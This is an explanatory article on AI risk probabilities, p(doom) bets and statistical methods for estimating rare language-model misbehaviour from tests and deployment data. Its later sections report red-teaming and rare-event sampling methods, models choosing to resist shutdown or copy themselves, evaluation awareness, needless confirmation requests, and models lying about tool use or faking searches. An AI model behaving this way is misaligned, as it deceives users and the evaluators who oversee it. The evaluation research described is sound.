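# Probability estimates of AI risk: what they mean, how they are checked and where they mislead

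## What does a probability of an AI risk mean?

Researchers, AI companies, governments and forecasters estimate the probability of harms from artificial intelligence. Some estimates concern ordinary product faults, such as how often a chatbot misleads its users, while others concern unprecedented disasters, up to human extinction. They are all percentages, and people quote them side by side, although the evidence behind them ranges from counts of recorded conversations to one person's considered guess.

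The same mathematics applies whatever a probability is taken to measure. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 (0% and 100%). The probabilities of a claim and of its denial add up to 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. The Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov set out rules of this kind as axioms in 1933. Anyone can use them to compute new probabilities from old ones, but the axioms don't provide the starting numbers or specify what a probability measures.

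### Test rates, deployment rates and credences

Here are three statements about AI: "The model gave an unsafe answer to 2% of the prompts in our test," "After release, the model will mislead its users in 10 of every 100,000 replies," and "There is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100."

The 2% is a test rate, the share of test runs in which a model showed a given behaviour. It describes past runs, so anyone with the transcripts can count again. It holds only for those prompts and that way of judging the answers. Testers often choose prompts for their difficulty, so a model with an alarming test rate may seldom misbehave in ordinary use. A test rate can also change when the grader that marks answers as unsafe changes. When OpenAI compared models of its GPT-5 series in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), it had to recompute the older test rates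 because the grader had since changed.

The figure of 10 in 100,000 is a forecast of a deployment rate, the share of real uses in which a released model shows the behaviour. Nobody knows this rate before release, but it can be counted afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* takes the openings of recent real conversations, has the unreleased model write the next reply, counts the misbehaviour, and repeats the measurement on real traffic after release. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 20 of 27 comparisons between models, each for one category of misbehaviour. Test rates on deliberately challenging prompts did so in 16, while random guessing would get 13 or 14. A test rate can therefore be counted accurately and still predict the deployment rate poorly.

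The 5% for extinction is a credence, which is how strongly a person or group believes a claim, given their evidence. It can't be measured as a frequency, because there are no test runs to count or traffic to sample, only a single outcome in which humanity either dies out by 2100 or doesn't.

### Events that happen at most once

The oldest dispute about probability concerns this difference. On the frequency reading, a probability is the number of times something happened divided by the number of occasions on which it could have happened. The Victorian logician John Venn wrote, of the proportion of boys and girls among births, that "probability is nothing but that proportion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) treats this remark as a classic statement of the view. Test rates and deployment rates fit this definition easily.

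If probability is the frequency with which an outcome actually occurs, a coin tossed exactly once has a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair or biased it is. A coin that is never tossed has no probability of heads at all, which is odd, since a coin that nobody measures still has a diameter. Philosophers call the difficulty with one-off events the problem of the single case. Human extinction by 2100 is a very clear example, because it can happen only once and its frequency will be either 0 or 1.

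Some frequentists appeal to imaginary repetitions, so that the probability of heads is the proportion of heads there would be if the tossing never stopped. This is already questionable for a coin. For a civilisation, we would have to imagine an endless series of twenty-first centuries, alike in some respects and different in others, and the frequency reading doesn't specify which respects should stay fixed. The mathematician Richard von Mises, who worked out a strict version of the theory, accepted that it excludes single cases. He held that the phrase "probability of death" has no meaning when it refers to a single person.

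The other option is to place the event in a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough for their frequency to be informative. The problem is that an event fits many classes, which can give different frequencies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who asks for his chance of living to 80. He is a male, a non-smoker and a philosophy professor, and the proportion who reach 80 differs among those groups. The possible classes for extinction through AI differ even more, such as extinct species, earlier dangerous technologies, or meetings between a stronger human group and a weaker one. Such a class may well inform a forecast, but somebody has to judge that it is relevant and how far to depart from it, so the forecast is no longer a count of past cases.

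### Degrees of belief and the betting argument

The rival interpretation treats a probability as a measure of confidence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey developed this view in 1926, and its most uncompromising advocate was the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability*, de Finetti (1951) treats a probability as the actual belief of a particular person, always about a single trial. On this view, a coin toss, tomorrow's weather and extinction by 2100 all have probabilities, as long as someone has an opinion about them.

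Both men used bets to measure opinions. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if a claim turns out true and nothing if it turns out false. A person's credence in the claim is 5% if they would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket at $5.

This definition comes with an argument for obeying the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.51 in a claim and also 0.51 in its denial, so that the two add up to more than 1. He will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the claim is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. Together the tickets cost him $1.02 and pay exactly $1, whatever happens. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book. An opponent can construct one against anyone whose credences break the rules, but not against someone whose credences obey them.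 The encyclopedia notes that Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and scholars still argue over what he meant to prove. The loss is best seen as a symptom of an underlying fault, which is that the man values the same thing at two different prices.

The argument requires only that a person's credences be "coherent", meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Coherence constrains how credences relate to each other, but not how well they match the world. Someone who gives extinction by 2100 a 90% chance and survival a 10% chance is coherent, and so is someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-million chance and survival the rest.

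Most people who accept the degree-of-belief reading therefore add further constraints, one of which is that credences should match known frequencies. Suppose a person knows that a model misleads its users in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and knows nothing else relevant to the next reply. Their credence that the next reply will mislead should then be 0.0001. This principle lets people base their credences on rates measured in testing and deployment. It doesn't help with extinction, because there is no frequency to match.

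This is why people often complain that anyone who puts a percentage on an AI catastrophe has made the number up. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities*, an online introduction for sceptics, answers with a comparison to temperature. A person without a thermometer may not know whether a room is at 21 or 23 degrees but can be very sure that it isn't at 15, and a rough probability is informative in the same way. The essay adds that people who reject a figure of 20% as unknowable often go on to act as though the figure were 0%, which is also a number, and one nobody has defended. That second reply seems right, but the comparison with temperature is weaker than it looks. People guess the temperature of a room tolerably well because they have checked their guesses against thermometers many times, and nobody has ever had such feedback on how likely extinction is.

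### Bets on extinction

The bet that defines a credence needs a moment at which somebody pays. After human extinction nobody pays and nobody collects. A ticket worth $100 in that event is worthless even to a person who is certain that extinction is coming, so the price that he would give for it reveals nothing about his beliefs. (People do make such bets. During the solar eclipse of August 1999, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man in Britain placed one that would have paid a million pounds if the world came to an end.)

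A bet on AI catastrophe can partly work if the optimist pays first. *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* gives the terms of a 2017 bet between the economist Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky, who is well known for warning of AI catastrophe. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 immediately, so Yudkowsky would have the use of the money even if the world later ended. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

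We can't infer Yudkowsky's credence from these terms alone, because the break-even credence depends on the return the pessimist could earn on the money. Ignoring interest, he breaks even at a credence of 50%, since he receives $100 for certain and has an even chance of owing $200 in 2030. If he can earn 2% a year above inflation, the break-even credence falls to about 35%. At 5.5% it falls to roughly zero, because $100 would double in thirteen years without any bet. Caplan wrote that he saw the wager primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

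In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) repeats the wager with a new opponent, paying $250 up front for $500 on the same final date. Money that doubles in under four years earns more than 18% a year, so interest explains much less of this bet than of the first, and belief in doom presumably explains more. Caplan also argues that people who took their own pessimism seriously would borrow massively and enjoy their last years. That doesn't follow, because someone who is 80% sure of doom still has a one-in-five chance of living on with the debts, and may not much want what the money would buy.

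Bets are therefore a poor way to measure beliefs about extinction. The case for coherent credences still holds, because it doesn't depend on anyone collecting on a bet. We can define a person's credence by the odds they regard as fair, whether or not they would take the bet. We can also ask about preferences, as Ramsey did. For example, we can ask whether the person would rather let history run its course or let a lottery with a known 10% chance of extinction decide. Their credence would be the lottery's chance of extinction at which they have no preference between the two.

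In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce gave an argument that relies on neither money nor preference. He assigned the value 1 to a true claim and 0 to a false one, and measured how far a person's credences are from those values, for instance by adding up the squared distances. For the man in the earlier example, with 0.51 in a claim and 0.51 in its denial, the total is 0.49² + 0.51², or 0.5002, whether the claim is true or false. With 0.50 in each, his total would have been 0.5000, so he would have been closer to the truth in either case. Joyce proved that for every incoherent set of credences, some other set is closer to the truth however things turn out, on any measure of distance with certain plausible properties.

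The rules of probability therefore apply to forecasts of doom. Nobody can coherently give extinction by 2050 a higher probability than extinction by 2100, or give extinction a probability of 10% and "extinction or permanent loss of human control" a probability of 5%.

### How evidence changes a credence

Coherent credences also have to move in a definite way when evidence arrives. The probability held before the evidence is the prior and the one held after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects them. For a claim H and a piece of evidence E:

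P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ [P(E given H) × P(H) + P(E given not-H) × P(not-H)]

Suppose a person has a prior of 5% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. She then learns that a new AI system hid its aims from its developers during training. She thinks the chance of such news was 60% if AI will cause extinction by 2100 and 30% if it won't. Bayes' rule gives her a posterior of (0.60 × 0.05) ÷ (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.95) = 0.030 ÷ 0.315, or about 9.5%.

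The 60% and 30% affect the answer only through their ratio, so 2% and 1% would have given the same result. Odds make this easier to see. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19, and evidence that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false doubles those odds to 2 to 19. That is a probability of 2 in 21, or about 9.5%. Even after evidence that sounds dramatic, she is still more than 90% confident that humanity will survive the century.

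A credence, then, is always relative to a starting point and to a body of evidence, and two careful people can differ in either. A colleague with a prior of 1% who accepts the same news and the same ratio arrives at about 2%. Another who began at 5% but has also seen a second, independent piece of evidence of equal strength stands at 17%. None of them has made a mistake. (Nor does the figure of 9.5% by itself show how much evidence lies behind it.)

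De Finetti pointed out that, under mild conditions, people with different priors move closer together as their shared experience grows, but this can take a great deal of experience. Suppose the two people who began at 5% and 1% share six independent pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if the claim is true. They would then be at 77% and 39%, which is 38 percentage points apart instead of 4. After twenty such pieces, they would agree to within a hundredth of a point. Nobody has twenty independent pieces of evidence about extinction through AI, and people who argue about it usually also disagree about how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true. For example, one person sees a deceptive model as a warning, while another sees a fault that engineers found and will fix.

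For someone with no idea how likely doom is, 50% is not a neutral starting point, because the figure depends on how the possibilities are divided. If they are "doom" and "no doom", equal shares give doom 50%. If they are extinction, permanent loss of control and neither, equal shares give the two bad outcomes 67% between them. De Finetti made a similar point about the weather. Not knowing the temperature is different from believing it is zero degrees, and zero is a different temperature in Celsius than in Fahrenheit.

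### Calibration

If coherence doesn't tie credences to the world, the usual candidate for what does is calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the claims she gives a 10% probability come true, about half of those she gives 50%, and so on. *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* recommends practice with quizzes, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, which all supply many questions with known answers.

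Checking calibration takes many forecasts, because calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains, she may still have been right, since it should rain on one in ten such days. A single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it can favour one forecaster over another. If a rival gave a 50% chance, rain was five times as likely under the rival's forecast as under hers. By Bayes' rule, the rain should therefore multiply the odds on the rival's forecast, relative to hers, by five.

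If humanity survives to 2101, a forecaster who gave extinction before then a 1% chance will have given survival 99%, and one who gave extinction 10% will have given survival 90%. The ratio of 99% to 90% is 1.1, so survival would barely help anyone choose between the two forecasters, even though one thought the danger ten times as great. Survival would be strong evidence only against very high forecasts of extinction, such as 90%. Forecasters can still build a record on other questions. Superforecasters, for example, have proven records on short-range questions, but it is disputed whether a good record of that kind carries over to extinction.

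### What "p(doom)" refers to

All of this assumes that the credence is about a definite claim. The most familiar number in debates over AI is "p(doom)", slang for a person's probability that AI will cause a disaster for humanity, and people usually leave the claim behind it vague. Some people mean extinction. Others include disempowerment, in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future, or a catastrophe that kills a large part of humanity but lets the rest recover. The period may end in 2030 or 2100, or have no end. The probability is also often conditional on something unstated, most commonly that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

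These choices can move the number a long way while the underlying opinion stays fixed. Imagine a person who thinks it 60% likely that someone will build AGI by 2100. If that happens, she expects extinction by 2100 with a probability of 10%, disempowerment without extinction with 15%, and a disaster that kills over a billion people but leaves the survivors in charge with 5%. Without AGI she expects none of them. She can then give any of these answers truthfully:

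| What she takes "doom" to mean | Her answer |
|---|---|
| Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Extinction by 2100, if someone builds AGI | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment by 2100 | 15% |
| Extinction, disempowerment or over a billion deaths by 2100 | 18% |
| The same, if someone builds AGI | 30% |

A probability of an AI risk can also depend on how people respond to it. A person may think the risk is 20% if governments do nothing and 5% if they regulate strictly. If she thinks strict regulation is 40% likely and inaction 60% likely, her overall estimate is 14%. Someone who hears only "20%" cannot tell whether it is an overall estimate or one that assumes governments do nothing.

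People who bet money on doom have to define it more carefully. Under the terms Caplan published for his bet with Yudkowsky, the world has not ended if biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, so Caplan wins even if AI rules the survivors. He also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI they control to end the world. Yudkowsky's side of the bet therefore covers much less than most people would call doom.

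Another wager shows how much disagreement can remain once the terms are clear. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn puts AGI zero to five years away and the chance of doom at about 90% if it comes. His opponent puts the risk of extinction at one in ten million per year over the next ten years. These figures can't be compared directly, because Colbourn's is the probability of doom given AGI, while his opponent's is an annual rate of extinction from any cause. Over ten years, the opponent's figure comes to about one in a million. Colbourn's comes to about 90% if AGI arrives on his schedule and doom follows within the decade. Even if only a tenth of the doom he predicts were extinction, the two estimates would still differ by a factor of 90,000.

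## What can a limited number of tests show about how often a model will misbehave?

Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times and never see a serious fault. The failure rate in testing is 0%, but the rate in deployment may well be higher. A model that misbehaves on average once in 5,000 uses would pass this test about 82% of the time.

### What a clean record rules out

Let p be the true rate of misbehaviour and n the number of runs. If the runs are independent, so that the outcome of one tells nothing about the next, the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. The usual upper bound on p is the rate at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

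(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 clean runs the bound is 0.3%, and at that rate 10 million uses would produce 30,000 failures. A single failure among the 1,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.47%. To lower the bound to one in a million, testers would need three million clean runs.

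The 95% means that a tester who used this method on many models would set the bound too low for at most about 5% of them. How confident to be that this particular model's rate is below 0.3% also depends on a prior, meaning how likely different rates seemed before the tests, so it need not be 95%.

One common choice is the uniform prior, which treats all rates between 0% and 100% as equally likely. After n clean runs, Bayes' rule gives a posterior with a mean of 1/(n + 2). Another is the Jeffreys prior, named after the geophysicist and statistician Harold Jeffreys, who wanted a rule that gives equivalent results whether people express the unknown as a rate or, say, as odds. It puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and its posterior mean is 0.5/(n + 1). After 1,000 clean runs the results are:

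| Prior | Mean estimate | 95% upper limit | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.10% | 0.30% | about 10,000 |
| Jeffreys | 0.05% | 0.19% | about 5,000 |

The choice of prior alone doubles the estimate, and neither prior describes what a developer is likely to believe. The uniform prior gives a 50% chance that the model misbehaves in more than half of its uses, and only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the rate is below 0.1%. The Jeffreys prior puts that second chance at 2%. A developer who knows how often earlier versions of the model misbehaved should base the prior on those rates instead.

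The prior matters so much here because there are no failures to count. With ten failures in 1,000 runs, the two estimates would be 1.10% and 1.05%, and the choice between them would hardly matter. A test record with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but gives almost no information about how low the rate is, since the record is compatible with both one failure in 5,000 uses and one in five billion.

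### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Testers can learn more from the same queries if they don't just score each reply as a pass or fail. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each at random from probabilities it has just computed. The same query can therefore get thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. When they took one reply to each request, always choosing the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. Some of that rise could come from the automated judge, because a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply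 in 10,000 would flag at least one reply in 63% of batches of 10,000 harmless replies. But the same judge flagged replies to only 17.9% of the same requests for Olmo-3-7B, so a constant rate of false alarms can't explain most of the 74%.

A query that didn't produce the bad behaviour when tested may still produce it later, and some queries are far more likely to do so than others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) built a forecasting method on this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. Most of them worked at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They start by measuring the "elicitation probability" of each test query, which is the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. They can estimate it by sampling many replies and counting how many show the behaviour. If the behaviour is writing one specific sentence, they can also compute the probability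 directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes much less computation.

Most queries have tiny elicitation probabilities, and much of the risk comes from the few with the largest. A deployment with more queries is likely to include worse ones. The method therefore estimates how the worst query gets worse as the number of queries grows. It converts each elicitation probability p into a score:

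ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with the probability, from −2.63 at one in a million to −1.53 at 1% and 0.37 at 50%. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Jones and colleagues assume that, among the highest scores, ln S(ψ) falls along a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(ln n + b)/a, the score that one query in n exceeds. They then convert that score back into a probability.

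For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has one above 1%. The corresponding scores are −1.93 and −1.53, so each tenfold increase in queries adds about 0.4 to the score. If that trend continues, one query in 10,000 should have an elicitation probability above roughly 5%, and one in 100,000 above 13%. The tester would forecast that a deployment with 100,000 queries will include one that produces the behaviour in about one of every eight attempts, although no query in the test produced it more than about once in 100 attempts.

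The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value approximately follows one of three known distributions, and the line holds for one of them, the Gumbel distribution. Jones and colleagues support using the Gumbel distribution by analogy to the regular way a model's errors shrink with more training, and by the fit to their own data, but neither guarantees that the line continues beyond the queries they tested.

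The researchers tested the method on simulated deployments, where they could measure the outcomes. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared the forecasts with the results on up to 90,000 others, or on up to 500,000 queries drawn with repetition. In a separate experiment, they wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and asked a Claude model two-option questions under each. One option was always a misaligned action, such as seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table gives the size of a typical error, converted from the average errors on a logarithmic scale. It also includes a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a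 line to the highest ten.

| What they forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst query, for a specific harmful sentence | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Chance that the sentence appears at least once in the deployment | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold, for a revealing keyword | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
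| Highest probability of choosing the misaligned option | factor of 1.1 | factor of 1.3 |

The results for misaligned actions look excellent, but they come from multiple-choice questions where the probabilities were often already large. The forecasts for harmful sentences are much less accurate. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their worst-query forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for the bell curve. When the researchers sampled full replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for useful instructions in any wording, the typical error was only a factor of 1.5, though on at most 10,000 queries.

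Jones and colleagues simulated deployments at most 1,000 times larger than their tests, while real ones can involve billions of queries. They expect the line to extend "seamlessly" to such numbers, but their own results give some reason to doubt this. When they used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating attacks, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. The line is also fitted to ten queries, so one unusual query can tilt it.

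### Sampling failures that are too rare to wait for

The forecasts depend on accurate elicitation probabilities (the chance that a given query produces a harmful reply), and plain sampling is a slow way to estimate them. If that chance is one in a million, a tester will need about a million replies to see a harmful one. Several groups have adapted methods from physics and engineering that make rare failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate for the increase.

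Importance sampling is the best-known way to estimate the rate of rare misbehavior from a limited number of tests. The tester builds an altered model that misbehaves more often, samples its replies, and weights each bad reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the original model gives a certain bad reply once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model gives it once in five, the reply will appear about 200 times in 1,000 samples from the altered model. Each appearance has a weight of 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005, so the weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives about one in 10,000, which is the original model's true rate.

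Angell and colleagues made their altered models by adding a fixed vector to the numbers that the model computes internally as it writes, which shifts it away from refusing. With this method they matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 samples for probabilities near one in 10,000. (Their brute-force check used 10,000 samples per query, so it can't confirm anything much rarer.)

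They then used the method to test how much the wording of a request matters. Another model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each harmful request, none meant to trick the target model. For one request, about how to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst paraphrase. A tester who used only the original wording would have concluded that the request was safe. Angell and colleagues also found that estimates from 30% of the paraphrases predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well. But a random split usually puts versions of the same request in both groups, which makes the prediction easier than it would be for new topics.

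Importance sampling can give badly wrong estimates if the altered model fails in only some of the ways the original can. The missing kinds of failure have large weights but hardly ever turn up in the sample, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high. To reduce this problem, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, train the altered model to fail more often while penalising it for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, whose true probabilities they could establish independently. For the rarest events in their most easily verified set, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. On GPT-2, a small model from 2019, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in ten million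 were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, using 128 samples. That is impressive for events that plain sampling would almost never find, but the largest model they tested has 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than present-day flagship models.

Another approach, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of less rare steps. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the probabilities of passing successive thresholds, so six steps with a probability of one in ten each give a probability of one in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that leaves the model unchanged and uses more of the samples on partly written replies that seem to be heading towards the failure.

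In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply splitting to prompts. Their method, RareTrap, needs only a model's replies, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. They looked for extremely long replies and endless repetition, two faults that waste computing power. In one test, they estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 6,000 tokens. They began with 1,000 random prompts, and a tenth of the replies reached 492 tokens. They then generated variations on the prompts behind those replies, keeping only variations whose replies also reached 492 tokens. A tenth of the replies in this new set reached 1,022 tokens. Another round raised the threshold to 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% of the replies reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 0.023%. This took 3,700 runs. With the same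 number of runs, plain sampling would find less than one such reply on average.

Eshra and colleagues checked their averaged estimates against plain sampling in four cases, and the two agreed each time. But a computer assembled the prompts from random points in the vocabulary of a second language model, and nobody would expect users to write such prompts. When Eshra and colleagues replaced the second model with another, the estimates for the same target changed by up to two orders of magnitude. They therefore present their figures as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

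These methods are hard to compare because each group tests its own on different events. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a common test in *PosteriorBench*. They sampled 50 million replies to each of 20 ordinary prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and searched the billion replies for seven easily recognised features, such as a swear word, a Chinese character or a mention of goblins. From these they chose 21 combinations of prompt and feature, with known probabilities between about one in 100,000 and one in ten. They then tested how well they could estimate those probabilities using various altered models and 960 samples.

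The best methods that required no training, which rely on instructions written by another language model, typically gave estimates that were wrong by a factor of between 20 and 90. Steering of the kind that Angell and colleagues use failed to produce the feature often enough on nine of the 21 tasks, and its success depended more on what the feature was than on how rare it was. The most accurate method trained the altered model on real examples of the behaviour, but was still wrong by a factor of about four after roughly four million runs. Plain sampling would have been more accurate with the same number of runs, since four million replies contain about 40 instances of even the rarest feature, enough to estimate its rate to within about 16%. When an altered model matched the original's failures poorly, its estimate was usually too low.

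These results are much less encouraging than those of Yang and colleagues, most likely because the two groups gave their methods different information. Xun and colleagues provided only whether a reply showed the feature. Yang and colleagues trained with a signal that also measures how close a reply comes to the event, and RareTrap uses length or repetition in the same way. The new methods can make tests far more efficient when such a measure exists, but there may be no obvious one for many of the most serious failures, such as an agent deleting a company's database. For those, testers may have to count how often the failure occurs.

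### Five assumptions behind the estimates

These calculations, including the rule of three, depend on assumptions about how the test relates to real use. When an assumption fails, the result is too high or too low, and sometimes people can work out by how much.

Tests provide less information when their runs aren't independent. Suppose that a model always fails on 1% of topics and never on the rest. If testers run it once on each of 1,000 randomly chosen topics, the chance of seeing no failures is about one in 23,000. If they instead choose 50 topics and run each 20 times, the chance is 61%, even though the total number of runs is the same. They have in effect tested only 50 times, so the upper bound on the failure rate after a clean record should be about 6% instead of 0.3%. Treating dependent runs as independent doesn't push the average estimate up or down, but it makes the estimate look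 more precise than it is and, after a clean record, makes the upper bound too low.

An accurate estimate requires test inputs like those in real use. Deliberately difficult prompts usually make the estimate too high, while prompts that miss the situations in which the model fails make it too low. Tests are more likely to miss those situations when users are trying to make the model misbehave, because these users change their queries in response to what works. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same source, and say they did not study what happens otherwise. Replaying recent real conversations, as OpenAI does, can bring test inputs closer to real use.

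An estimate of how often a model misbehaves applies to the version that was tested, and developers often keep working on a model after testing it. If they add a filter or train away a fault, the old estimate will be too high. If they give the model new tools, a longer memory or further training for another purpose, it may be too low. Importance sampling uses deliberately altered models, and a modest change to a model's internals can make a failure thousands of times more common. This doesn't show that an ordinary update would have the same effect, but it does make it unwise to carry a rate of one in a million over from one version to the next without testing again.

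**A reliable grader.** Let s be the share of real failures that the grader catches and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The measured rate is then

p × s + (1 − p) × f

If the true rate is one in 10,000 and the grader catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the measured rate will be about 0.11%, or about eleven times the true rate. When a behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real failures. People can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged reply, but they won't find the failures the grader missed, so the estimate will be too low. If the grader catches only half of all failures, the upper bound after 1,000 clean runs doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Angell and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable misaligned model might hide its harmful behaviour from the grader, which would then miss the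 most important failures.

Estimating how often a model will misbehave from a limited number of tests assumes that it behaves the same way in tests as in real use. But a model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. If it behaves better, the estimate will be too low. The estimate can also be too high, for instance if the model takes an artificial scenario for a game and does things it would not do in earnest.

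Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Only about 100 of the 1,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour there rises from 0.3% to 3%. If it recognises every test, clean runs can't set any limit on that rate, however many there are. More efficient sampling doesn't help, because it only measures more precisely how the model responds to the test.

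## Do predicted rates of misbehaviour hold after a model is released?

Developers can check a predicted rate of misbehaviour by counting how often the model misbehaves after release. OpenAI did this for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and reported the predicted and observed rates in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Most of the predictions were close, but overall they were no more accurate than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one.

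### How OpenAI made the predictions

The procedure has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count each known kind of misbehaviour in the replies, and fix the resulting rates as the predictions.
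5. After release, count again in real conversations with the new model, using the same graders.

The researchers applied this to GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, in the "Thinking" versions that reason at length before they answer. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. Eleven of the 20 categories cover harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence. The other nine mostly cover dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. GPT-5 Thinking graded both the simulated and the real replies.

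The predictions for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their predictions and statistical tests on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. The main results use these later predictions.

### How close the predictions came

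To measure accuracy, the researchers divided the larger of the predicted and observed rates by the smaller. A prediction of 10 per 100,000 replies therefore has a multiplicative error of 2 if the observed rate is 20, and also if it is 5. This treats rare and common faults alike. A miss of 5 per 100,000 hardly matters for a fault with a rate of 300, but it is a serious mistake for one with a rate of 2. (Jeffreys smoothing, which adds half a case to each count, avoids division by zero.)

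OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the same work, gives the median error across all the deployments as 1.5. The table shows some results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Observed rate, GPT-5.2 | Predicted rate, GPT-5.4 | Observed rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
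| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. In 15 of the 20 categories, the prediction was within a factor of two of the observed rate. The other five predictions were all too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The worst by far was for calculator hacking, which occurred at 21 times the predicted rate. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search.

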